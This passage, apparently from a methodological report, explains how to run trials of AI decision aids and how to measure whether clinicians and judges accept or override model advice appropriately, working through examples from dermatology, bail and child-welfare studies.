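### Whom to randomise

Randomising by case, as Dane County did, gives the most information from a small number of people, because each person's skill affects both groups equally. But people in the trial see the model in only some of their cases, so they gain less experience with it than if they saw it in every case. Wang and Baiocchi derive the resulting bias for three simple patterns of behaviour. The table applies their formulas to a long trial with a model that is right 80% of the time and appears in half of cases. In this example, seeing the model's output at first makes people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and experience can change that by up to another 20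 points.

| What experience does | Real gain in accuracy under full use | Gain found by randomising cases |
|---|---|---|
| People follow the model more, right or wrong | 18 points | 12 points |
| People follow it less after seeing mistakes | 3.6 points | 4.8 points |
| People learn when it is right | 26 points | 16 points |

The trial can thus make a model look worse or better than it would be in full use. In the top row, accuracy rises as automation bias grows because the formulas assume that people agree with the model equally often whether it is right or wrong. If people in a real clinic started out good at catching the model's mistakes, growing automation bias could lower their accuracy, and a case-randomised trial would then be too favourable to the model.

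The formulas also assume that using the model in some cases doesn't change how judges decide cases without it. If a judge learns from the report and decides the other cases better too, the two groups become more alike and the trial understates the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi note that a test for spillover between cases in Dane County found none, but may have been too weak to detect it. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced one source of spillover by using only first arrests. In Utah, each defendant stayed in the same group for every later arrest.

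A trial can avoid the half-dose problem by giving some clinicians the model for every case and others for none. This design measures the global effect directly, and 69% of the reviewed trials randomised by decision maker in some form, but it reduces precision. Suppose each of 20 clinicians decides 100 cases, and 5% of the variation in accuracy comes from differences between clinicians. By a standard formula, the effective sample size is 2,000 divided by 1 + 99 × 0.05 (about 6), or roughly 340 independent cases. The design is unsuitable for a handful of judges, because one unusually good judge could decide the result.

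Clinicians who have the model may also affect the comparison group if they tell colleagues in the same department which patients it flags, or fill intensive care beds that other patients need. Randomising whole hospitals or departments prevents most of this, but again reduces the number of independent units. Only 11 of the 274 trials randomised groups of decision makers. A site-level trial makes sense for a health system with dozens of hospitals, or when a tool allocates a scarce resource.

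Another option is to have the same readers work with and without the model, which removes differences in skill between the two groups. The order matters, because a second look can improve answers even without a model, as the earlier trial of Prof. Valmed showed. A crossover trial therefore randomly assigns half the readers to start with the model and half without it. Its estimate can still be wrong if using the model changes how people work afterwards. Of the hypothetical physicians above, those who start with the model get 73% with it and, after a few months of use, 66% without it, so the model's apparent gain is 7 points. Those who start without it get 70% and later 73% with it, a gain of 3. The trial's average gain is 5 points, while the real overall effect is 3.

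Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to separate all four effects. Some clinicians always have the model, some never do, some start using it on staggered dates, and some begin with it and lose it on staggered dates. Researchers can detect habituation by comparing clinicians who have just started using the model with those who have used it throughout, and any loss of skill by comparing those who have just lost it with those who never had it.

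Few hospitals have enough clinicians to run this design well. In simulations where people followed the model more as they gained experience, the design needed at least 175 decision makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising cases, even when experience mattered a lot. When experience mattered little, it needed more than 3,600. The median trial in the review had 89 decision makers. A hospital that has a few dozen clinicians and mainly wants to know whether to buy a model would do better to randomise clinicians and run the trial long enough for their habits to settle.

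A court with two or three judges has little choice but to randomise cases. It can still learn something about spillover by comparing early cases with late ones and checking whether decisions made without the report drift over time. A court with more judges could use the two-level design that Raji and Liu mention, which also randomises how often each judge sees the report, for example in a quarter of cases for some judges and three-quarters for others. If the report's effect grows with that share, a trial that shows it in half of cases understates the effect of using it in all of them.

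### What to fix before the first case

- Name the systems to compare, and include the model alone only if handing over the decision is a real option.
- Define the decision, and record everything else the person can change at the same time, such as monitoring or extra tests.
- Define each outcome, the records it comes from and the length of follow-up. List the decisions that hide it.
- Write down a plausible range for the costs of a false positive and a false negative.
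- Freeze the model's version, prompt, thresholds and screen. Run it on every case, including those where people don't see the output, and store what it recommends.
- Decide who may see the output, and what they may tell the defendant or patient.
- Choose whether to randomise cases, people or sites, and how often each person sees the output. Give the job of assigning cases to someone who does not decide them.
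- Set a practice period, and the dates for comparing early decisions with late ones.
- State the smallest change in mistakes that would affect whether to adopt the model, and calculate how many cases and how many decision makers it takes to detect it.
- List the groups of defendants or patients to analyse separately, and decide whether to collect unaided judgments, which the trial needs if it is also to measure reliance case by case.
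- Agree on which results would lead to adopting the model, changing the workflow or dropping the project, and commit to publishing them either way.

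## Measuring whether people accept and override in the right cases

A trial can show that a model doesn't improve physicians' decisions but not explain why. Physicians may be ignoring good advice or following bad advice, and a hospital needs a different remedy for each. To tell which is happening, the hospital has to know what each physician would have answered without the model.

### What an override rate leaves out

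Many systems record how often people override the model, which is easy to do, but the number is hard to interpret. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and people override it in 30. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* how good or bad the final decisions could be.

| Which answers people override | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Final decisions that are right |
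|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's mistakes | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistakes and right answers at the same rate | 9 | 21 | 58 |
| Only the model's right answers | 0 | 30 | 40 |

The override rate is 30% in every row, and it is informative only when it is very high. People can't make more correct overrides than the model makes mistakes. If they override more than twice as often as the model is wrong, most of their overrides must be wrong, and the team must do worse than the model alone. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is an override rate of 20%.

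People with the same final accuracy can also differ widely in how well they choose when to override. With the same model, people who override 70 answers and people who override 10 can both finish with 60 right decisions. The first group could have caught all 30 of the model's mistakes but thrown out 40 right answers, while the second could have been wrong every time they overrode the model.

Asking people how much they trust the model doesn't measure whether they accept and override its advice in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of which also collected opinions such as trust or confidence. They point out that someone may trust a model highly just because it tends to agree with them.

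### Eight patterns of right and wrong

If people answer before they see the model's output, every case falls into one of eight patterns, depending on whether the first answer, the model's answer and the final answer were right. The table sorts 736 decisions this way. They were made by 46 physicians in the dermatology study of CORA described in the first section. The counts follow from figures that Chanda and colleagues report.

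| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

Adding up the rows gives the scores from the first section: 70.8% for the physicians' first answers, 87.5% for CORA and 82.6% for the final answers.

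The team finished with 36 fewer right answers than CORA. The physicians gained 31 by keeping their right answer when CORA was wrong. They lost 61 by ending with a wrong answer when CORA was right, and another 6 by dropping an answer that they and CORA both had right. Compared with their own first answers, the physicians gained 110 right answers and lost 23, a net gain of 87.

Some of the improvement could have come from physicians taking a second look at the questions, as the first section explained. But in the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first (the row with no decisions), physicians never got the right answer on the second look. This only hints that most of the 110 corrections came from CORA, because those 44 questions may have been unusually hard, and a wrong suggestion could have led physicians away from the right answer.

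Researchers label these patterns in different ways, and the choice changes the results a lot. In the oldest approach that Raees and Papangelis describe, any wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as relying on the model too much. CORA was wrong 92 times, and the final answer was also wrong in 66% of those cases. For most of these wrong final answers, the physician had already been wrong before seeing CORA's answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the cases where the person started out right, which gives a lower rate of 35% (17 of 48). For relying on the model too little, their approach gives a higher rate, 36% (61 of 171) compared with 10% (67 of 644) under the older one. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which cases each used as the denominator.

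### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the patterns in two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names are the adoption rate and the resistance rate:

- adoption rate = times the person switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one / times only the model was right at first
- resistance rate = times the person kept a right answer against the model's wrong one / times only the person was right at first

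Both rates leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the model's, because there is no way to tell whether someone who kept their answer was relying on the model. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer, which is that a physician who gave up a correct diagnosis because of the model is in a different ethical position from one who would have missed it anyway.

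The physicians using CORA adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3% (confidence interval 57% to 71%). They resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6% (51% to 78%).

Neither rate means much without the other. A person who accepted advice at random 70% of the time would have an adoption rate of about 70% and a resistance rate of about 30%. The two rates add up to 100% however often a person accepts at random, so only a higher total suggests that people can tell right advice from wrong. The total for the physicians using CORA was 129%.

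In an experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the model's answer, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | Adoption rate | Resistance rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101% |
| Answer with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108% |

Without highlights, people switched to the model's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They were reluctant to change their minds, and there is little sign that they could tell good advice from bad, although the researchers interpret the 71.9% resistance rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The highlights may have helped slightly. Adoption rose by nine points, which was borderline statistically significant, and resistance did not change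 detectably.

How much each rate matters depends on how often it comes into play. If people never drop an answer they share with the model, and never correct a mistake they share with it, then

- team's right answers = cases both got right + adoption rate × cases only the model got right + resistance rate × cases only the person got right

In the CORA study, only the model was right in 171 cases and only the physician in 48. Raising the adoption rate for right advice by ten points would have added about 17 right answers, while the same rise in resistance to wrong advice would have added about 5. Even physicians who resisted all the wrong advice would have needed to adopt more than 72% of the right advice to beat CORA. Chanda and colleagues placed their physicians in the "appropriate reliance" quadrant because both rates were above 50%, but the physicians adopted too little of the right advice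 to beat CORA.

### When citations persuade

CORA showed the source passages for each answer, and the physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer. Their reliance on CORA varied sharply with those ratings.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

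Physicians accepted far more advice, both right and wrong, when a citation seemed to support it. In 15 of the 23 cases where wrong advice seemed to have support, they gave up a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk, because a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Even so, relying on the citations would sometimes mislead them.

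The physicians lost 17 right answers by following wrong advice, but they missed 61 by not adopting right advice, including 33 where no citation seemed supportive. Even among the cases where no citation seemed supportive, CORA alone was right in 50 and the physician alone in 25. The 92% resistance rate on its own makes the physicians look better at judging advice than they were, because they also turned down two-thirds of the right advice.

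The study can't show that the citations caused the difference. CORA's answer was on the screen when the physicians rated the passages. The researchers told them to ignore whether they thought the answer was right, but a physician who found it convincing may still have rated its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that shows both right and wrong answers with supporting citations, citations that only share the answer's topic, contradicting citations, or no citations.

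Other kinds of explanation seem to involve a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples had a higher adoption rate than people who saw only which features mattered to the model, and a lower resistance rate than people who saw no explanation. Before buying a system that cites sources, a hospital could ask a few physicians to rate how convincing the citations are for answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong. If the ratings are similar, the citations won't help anyone catch a mistake.

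### When the team beats both

Campagner and colleagues prove exactly which patterns produce complementarity. They start with people who never depart from an answer they share with the model. In that case the team beats both the person and the model if, and only if, two things hold:

- When the person's answer prevails over the model's, it is right more often than wrong.
- When the model's answer prevails over the person's, it is right more often than wrong.

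This can be proved by counting right decisions. Compared with the model alone, the team gains one whenever the person rightly keeps their own answer over the model's, loses one whenever they wrongly do so, and scores the same whenever they take the model's answer. Compared with the person alone, the team gains one whenever the person rightly switches to the model's answer and loses one whenever they wrongly switch. If the model is more accurate than the person, a hospital needs to check only the condition about the person's answer, because a team that beats the model then also beats the person.

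People do sometimes depart from a shared answer, as in the six odd cases with CORA. Let d be the number of shared right answers that people drop, minus the number of shared mistakes that they correct. The team then beats both exactly when

- (right minus wrong when the person's answer prevails) > d, and
- (right minus wrong when the model's answer prevails) > d

In the CORA study, d was 6. The team chose the physicians' answers rightly 31 times and wrongly 61 times, a margin of −30, so it could not beat CORA. It chose CORA's answers rightly 110 times and wrongly 17 times, a margin of 93, so it beat the physicians alone.

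Campagner and colleagues then applied the conditions to the seven clinical datasets whose accuracy figures appeared in an earlier section. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the count of right answers first and wrong answers second, and the two rates are calculated from these counts.

| Study | Person's answer prevailed | Model's answer prevailed | Adoption rate | Resistance rate | Team beat both |
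|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 202, 238 | 46, 21 | 16% | 91% | No |
| Heart tracings | 71, 102 | 71, 12 | 41% | 86% | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 45, 9 | 38, 5 | 81% | 90% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 410, 649 | 376, 75 | 37% | 85% | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 336, 350 | 184, 61 | 34% | 85% | No |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 494, 345 | 174, 141 | 34% | 78% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 954, 251 | 827, 540 | 77% | 64% | Yes |

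In all seven studies, clinicians who switched to the model's answer were usually right to do so, and the team did better than the clinicians alone. The team also did better than the model alone in the three studies where clinicians who kept their own answer despite the model's disagreement were usually right. In those three studies, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the model to begin with.

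There is no fixed threshold that the two rates must reach for a team to achieve complementarity. Clinicians in the colitis study adopted only 34% of correct advice and still achieved it, while the physicians using CORA adopted 64% and did not. Rejecting correct advice lowered the colitis clinicians' accuracy less because they were slightly more accurate than the model, whereas CORA was far more accurate than the physicians who used it.

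In the other four studies, the model was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They suggest that when a model is much stronger, people come to rely on it too heavily and stop correcting its mistakes.

The counts don't fit that explanation well. Clinicians in those four studies resisted wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, so they were still correcting the model. They fell short because they also rejected most of its correct advice. Part of the problem in the bleeding study was that only the model was right in 1,025 cases, while only the clinician was right in 485, so a habit of rejecting the model's advice was bound to cause many errors.

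The diagnosis matters because it guides the choice of remedy. Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing people down, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the model's. The clinicians in these studies had already answered first, and encouraging them more to stand by their own judgment could have made the four teams perform worse.

The trap may still exist in daily practice, where people don't have to answer before seeing the model's answer and its record builds up over months. These datasets test for it only weakly, because five of the seven used a simulated AI system. Some of the results were also close. In the inflammation study, clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were right 336 times and wrong 350 times, a difference that chance could easily have reversed.

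### Sensible decisions that turn out wrong

The adoption and resistance rates are based on how each decision turned out. Suppose a physician drops her own answer whenever the model's has a 90% chance of being right. The model's answer will still be wrong one time in ten, and if her own answer was right in such a case, switching will lower her resistance rate even though her policy is good.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how often each is right on cases like it. Their measure uses four scores:

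- the baseline, which is the score of the person alone or the model alone, whichever is higher
- the benchmark, which is the best average score anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers case by case
- the best score anyone could expect while accepting the model's answer as often as the real people did
- the score that the real people achieved

The possible gain is the benchmark minus the baseline. The shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

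- reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at people's actual acceptance rate) / possible gain
- discrimination loss = (best score at people's actual acceptance rate − actual score) / possible gain

Reliance loss comes from accepting the model's answer too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss from accepting it in the wrong cases. In a hypothetical example, physicians and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases.

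| Kind of case | Cases | Model right | Physicians right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Blurred image | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Patient with earlier surgery | 30 | 6 | 24 |

Always following the model gives a baseline of 60 correct decisions, and following it except when the patient has had surgery gives a benchmark of 78. Suppose the physicians accept the model's answer in 50 cases and end up right in 62. With 50 acceptances, they could expect at most 74 correct decisions, by accepting the model's answer on all the clear images and 10 of the blurred ones. The reliance loss is 4/18, or 22%, and the discrimination loss is 12/18, or 67%. Persuading these physicians to accept more answers would help little unless they also learned that the model performs poorly on patients who have had surgery.

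Guo and colleagues used the measure to re-examine published experiments, including the one in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people explanations for a model's answers to law-school admission questions. People accepted too many of the model's answers, which the original researchers had suspected was why explanations had not helped, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, and general warnings to be more sceptical would not fix that.

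In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from a model that was far better at the task. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no change to the display could have produced much complementarity. The measure still showed that people who saw the model's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap over the text, though their reliance loss was similar.

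The main difficulty is calculating the benchmark. When every case is different, the data contain only one example of each, so a benchmark calculated directly from them assumes perfect hindsight. It then equals the ceiling on team accuracy from an earlier section, which real people cannot reach. Guo and colleagues also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions held. A hospital with a few hundred cases would have trouble doing the same. The measure also doesn't cover final answers that match neither the person's nor the model's.

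### Too few cases to judge resistance

Researchers can measure resistance only in cases where the model is wrong and the person is right, and a good model produces few of them. The CORA study had 48 such cases among 736 decisions, about one per physician, which is too few to measure any individual physician's resistance. The 34.8% resistance rate for wrong advice that seemed to have support is based on 23 cases, and its confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%.

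The more accurate a model is, the harder it is to measure how often physicians resist its wrong advice. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases and physicians, on their own, would be right in 70% of the cases it gets wrong. Only 3.5% of all cases would then show whether physicians keep a correct judgment when the model disagrees. Estimating how often they do so to within ten percentage points takes about 100 such cases, so a hospital would need records of more than 2,700 decisions, and even more if the same few physicians made them all.

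Counting harmful changes as a share of all cases can be misleadingly reassuring. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with a language model and 37.2% without one, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The researchers report that right answers rarely became wrong after clinicians saw the AI's suggestions. If the clinicians' errors were independent of the model's, unaided clinicians would have been right and the model wrong in only about 9% of cases. Harmful changes would therefore have been fairly rare even if clinicians had always accepted the model's suggestions.

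One solution is to include extra cases that the model gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right on 86% of reviews, but they chose the reviews they showed people so that it was wrong on half of them. People who notice so many mistakes may trust the model less than they would in practice. A hospital could add fewer known mistakes, measure the two rates, and then use the formula to calculate the team's accuracy from those rates and how often the model is right on the hospital's ordinary cases.

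Published rates of correct acceptance and override are a poor substitute for rates measured where the system is used. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used participants without expertise in the task, and about a third used a simulated AI system.

### When some mistakes cost more

The two rates and Campagner and colleagues' conditions weight all mistakes equally. Suppose radiologists override a model's "no disease" answer 80 times, correctly in 20 cases and wrongly in 60. By count alone, they should have accepted the model's answers. But if a missed disease does five units of harm and a needless follow-up does one, the overrides prevented 100 units of harm and caused 60.

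A hospital can deal with this by counting the patterns separately for patients with and without the disease, then weighting each count by how much harm the mistake does. Guo and colleagues' measure allows for differences in harm directly, because its scores can be in points or dollars instead of the number of right answers. The hospital has to account separately for the time people spend because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, a small gain in accuracy may not be worth long deliberation or constant monitoring.

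### Asking for an answer first changes the result

All of these measures require the person's unaided answer, and asking for it changes how people behave. In *Who Goes First?*, veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, as described earlier, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not make them slower.

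Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may become attached to their first guess, and that many real workflows have no step for recording one. But recording a first guess isn't always harmful. Guo and colleagues re-examined a 2021 experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to accepting the right number of predictions (a lower reliance loss) than those who saw it from the start, but were slightly worse at choosing which ones to accept (a higher discrimination loss).

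Most published rates therefore come from people who had to answer before seeing the model's advice, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Physicians who see the model's output from the start may well follow more of its advice, right or wrong, than those rates suggest.

A hospital can check this by asking physicians for an unaided answer first in a random tenth of cases and comparing the final decisions with those in the rest. If physicians override the model about as often in both groups, and are about as accurate, the rates from the sample are a reasonable guide to everyday use. If the groups differ, the rates apply only to cases where physicians answer first. The hospital could then require unaided answers in every case, if they also led to better decisions, or use the next section's methods for judging overrides without them.

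## Judging overrides in a system already in use

Most live systems record the model's output and the final decision, but not what the person would have decided without the model, so a court can't calculate the adoption and resistance rates from the previous section. Overrides are also hard to judge because the cases where people override the model differ from those where they accept its output, and because some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome (the selective labels problem described earlier).

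### How good overrides can look bad

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 400 defendants and detaining 100. The judge releases all 400, and also releases 50 of the 100.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | People | Would misbehave if released | Do court records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 400 | 40 (10%) | Yes |
| Detain | Release | 50 | 15 (30%) | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | 50 | 25 (50%) | No |

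In the first two rows, defendants are three times as likely to misbehave when the judge overrides the tool, but release counts as an override only for people the tool rated as riskier. It is fairer to compare the people released by override with the others the tool recommended detaining. If the judge had released 50 of the 100 people in that higher-risk group at random, about 20 would have misbehaved instead of 15.

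These overrides were also right if misconduct is twice as bad as needless detention. Under the threshold rule from an earlier section, the court should then detain anyone whose risk is at least one third. The 100 people have an average risk of 40%, so a court that knew only the tool's recommendation would detain them all. The 50 whom the judge released have an average risk of 30%. If each needless detention counts as one unit of harm, detaining those 50 would have prevented 15 cases of misconduct, or 30 units, and needlessly jailed 35 people, or 35 units.

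The manager can't do this calculation, because nobody knows how the people in the bottom row would have behaved. Missing outcomes can also make bad overrides look good. A needless detention never shows up as a mistake, so a judge who overrides the tool only when detaining people will appear to have made no bad overrides.

The misleading gap also appears in real data. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. People whom judges released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to misbehave than those released in line with it. That gap alone is almost no evidence of whether the overrides were good.

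### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

Angelova and colleagues found a better comparison, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

A judge may override the tool simply because she is more lenient than its designers, which isn't an error of prediction. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they estimate what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores:

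- effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among an equal share of defendants with the lowest scores

Some of the people with the lowest scores were in jail, so how they would have behaved on release is unknown. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, one judge releases 80% and 12% of those released misbehave, while another releases 90% and 13% of those released misbehave. A line through these two points, extended to a judge who releases everyone, gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges, for a range of score cutoffs.

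On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points), and about 69% did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random (standard error 14 points). The remaining 10% improved on the algorithm when they overrode it.

The averages show how a judge could do worse than chance. Of the defendants judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, but the researchers estimate that only 14.7% would have if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have misbehaved if released, a lower rate than among those who were released. That 9% could easily be off by ten points, because a small error in the 14.7% changes it a lot.

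Without the random rota, the researchers could only have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm somewhere between 0% and 98%, based on the extremes in which none or all of the detained people would have misbehaved. When they extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumed the best case for the judges, the share was still at least 87%.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the tool about as often, so a court could not have identified them from their override rates. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant faced charges for a serious violent crime committed while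 on release.

Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to grade most judges individually. The differences between judges did persist, though, with a correlation of 0.64 between their results in the first and second halves of their cases, after an adjustment for chance. A court could use this method to decide whether its override policy works, but would need far more data to discipline or reward a particular judge.

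The result may not apply where people learn more about each case. Judges in this city usually decided from the written report before the hearing, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. In Dane County, where the judge heard from the lawyers, the judge alone compared well with the PSA alone. The comparisons also differed, because the Dane County researchers evaluated the PSA at its own cut-offs, so its harshness counted against it, while Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness.

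### When a tool showed the wrong scores

Researchers have also used a software fault to study overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the screen marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

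For some time, the software fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, and so displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and checked whether workers had noticed that something was wrong. Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but 57% of those marked only because the score was wrong.

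The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. This suggests the workers had picked out families who needed attention, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases the workers closed.

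The study is good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly. It is weaker evidence of how much wrong scores influenced them, because the recalculated score is also only a prediction and nobody recorded what each worker would have done without a score. Workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked cases. They could also look up the correct information in the county's database and had learned the job before the tool arrived, advantages that users of other systems may lack.

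A randomised trial of the kind described earlier can give an agency firmer evidence on whether showing the score helps. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran such a field experiment with a child-protection algorithm.

### When the person has a different aim

A judge who overrides a risk score may be predicting badly or pursuing something the score doesn't measure. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment to help judges divert low-risk people from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that it led to longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter sentences for people with lower scores. The published version reports no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment, and attributes this to judges systematically departing from the recommendations.

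Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges' departures were related to defendants' age, employment and marital status, and that these characteristics were associated with more lenient sentences. Race was also related to overrides, as the next section discusses. A sentence is partly a punishment, so a judge may think a young defendant deserves less of it even if young people are more likely to reoffend. An override made for this reason may be a defensible sentence even if it predicts reoffending poorly. This problem was smaller in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

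Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. They assumed that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. The bail example at the start of this section shows how that assumption can fail, so their simulation is only a rough guide.

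### Habits and skills change

A tool may influence decisions less as time passes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this happened in Virginia. Stevenson found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where a legal requirement to consider risk scores changed bail decisions at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits (discussed in Stevenson and Doleac, 2018). In both states, an evaluation of only the first few months would have overstated the lasting effect.

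People can also lose the skill they need to override a model well. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres started using AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

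This drop may reflect lost skill, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so the patients who had colonoscopies without AI and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. Finding fewer adenomas also doesn't show how many the doctors missed. A hospital can check for lost skill by having doctors work without the model on a random sample of cases, or on the same set of old recordings every year. Using recordings is safer for patients and keeps the difficulty of the cases constant.

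### A better model can undo good overrides

A more accurate update can make the team perform worse, as mentioned earlier, because users no longer know which mistakes to expect. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues measured how well a new version preserves what users have learned:

- compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose a model always fails on patients who have had surgery and never on anyone else. A physician who has learned this decides the surgery cases without the model and gets 18 of 20 yes-or-no cases right. The supplier then fixes the problem, but the new version makes 10 mistakes among the other 80 patients.

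| | Model right, other patients (80) | Model right, surgery patients (20) | Team right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 0 | 98 |
| New version, physician keeps the same habits | 70 | 20 | 88 |
| New version, physician accepts every answer | 70 | 20 | 90 |

The model's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but its compatibility with the old version is only 87.5%, because it is right in only 70 of every 80 cases that the old version got right. The team does worse even if the physician learns to trust the model on surgery patients, because the new mistakes follow no pattern that she can spot.

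The override record would also be misleading. With the old version, the physician overrode 18 answers, all correctly. With the new version, her answers on surgery patients differ from the model's only in the two cases she gets wrong. A manager would see her overrides fall from 18 to 2 and their success rate from 100% to zero, although her decisions on those patients have not changed.

Bansal and colleagues proposed training each new version with an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. A hospital that buys its model can't train it this way, but it can run both versions on past cases before it switches. It should then tell users which kinds of case the new version gets wrong, and analyse overrides separately for each version.

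### Pressure to accept

People may also accept a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a period when bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks judges face less blame for releasing someone who reoffends if the algorithm recommended leniency. A rise in agreement after a court introduces recommendations therefore does not show that judges learned anything from them.

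Public attention can push judges the other way. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. So overrides in the weeks before an election are a poor guide to how those judges use the tool the rest of the time.

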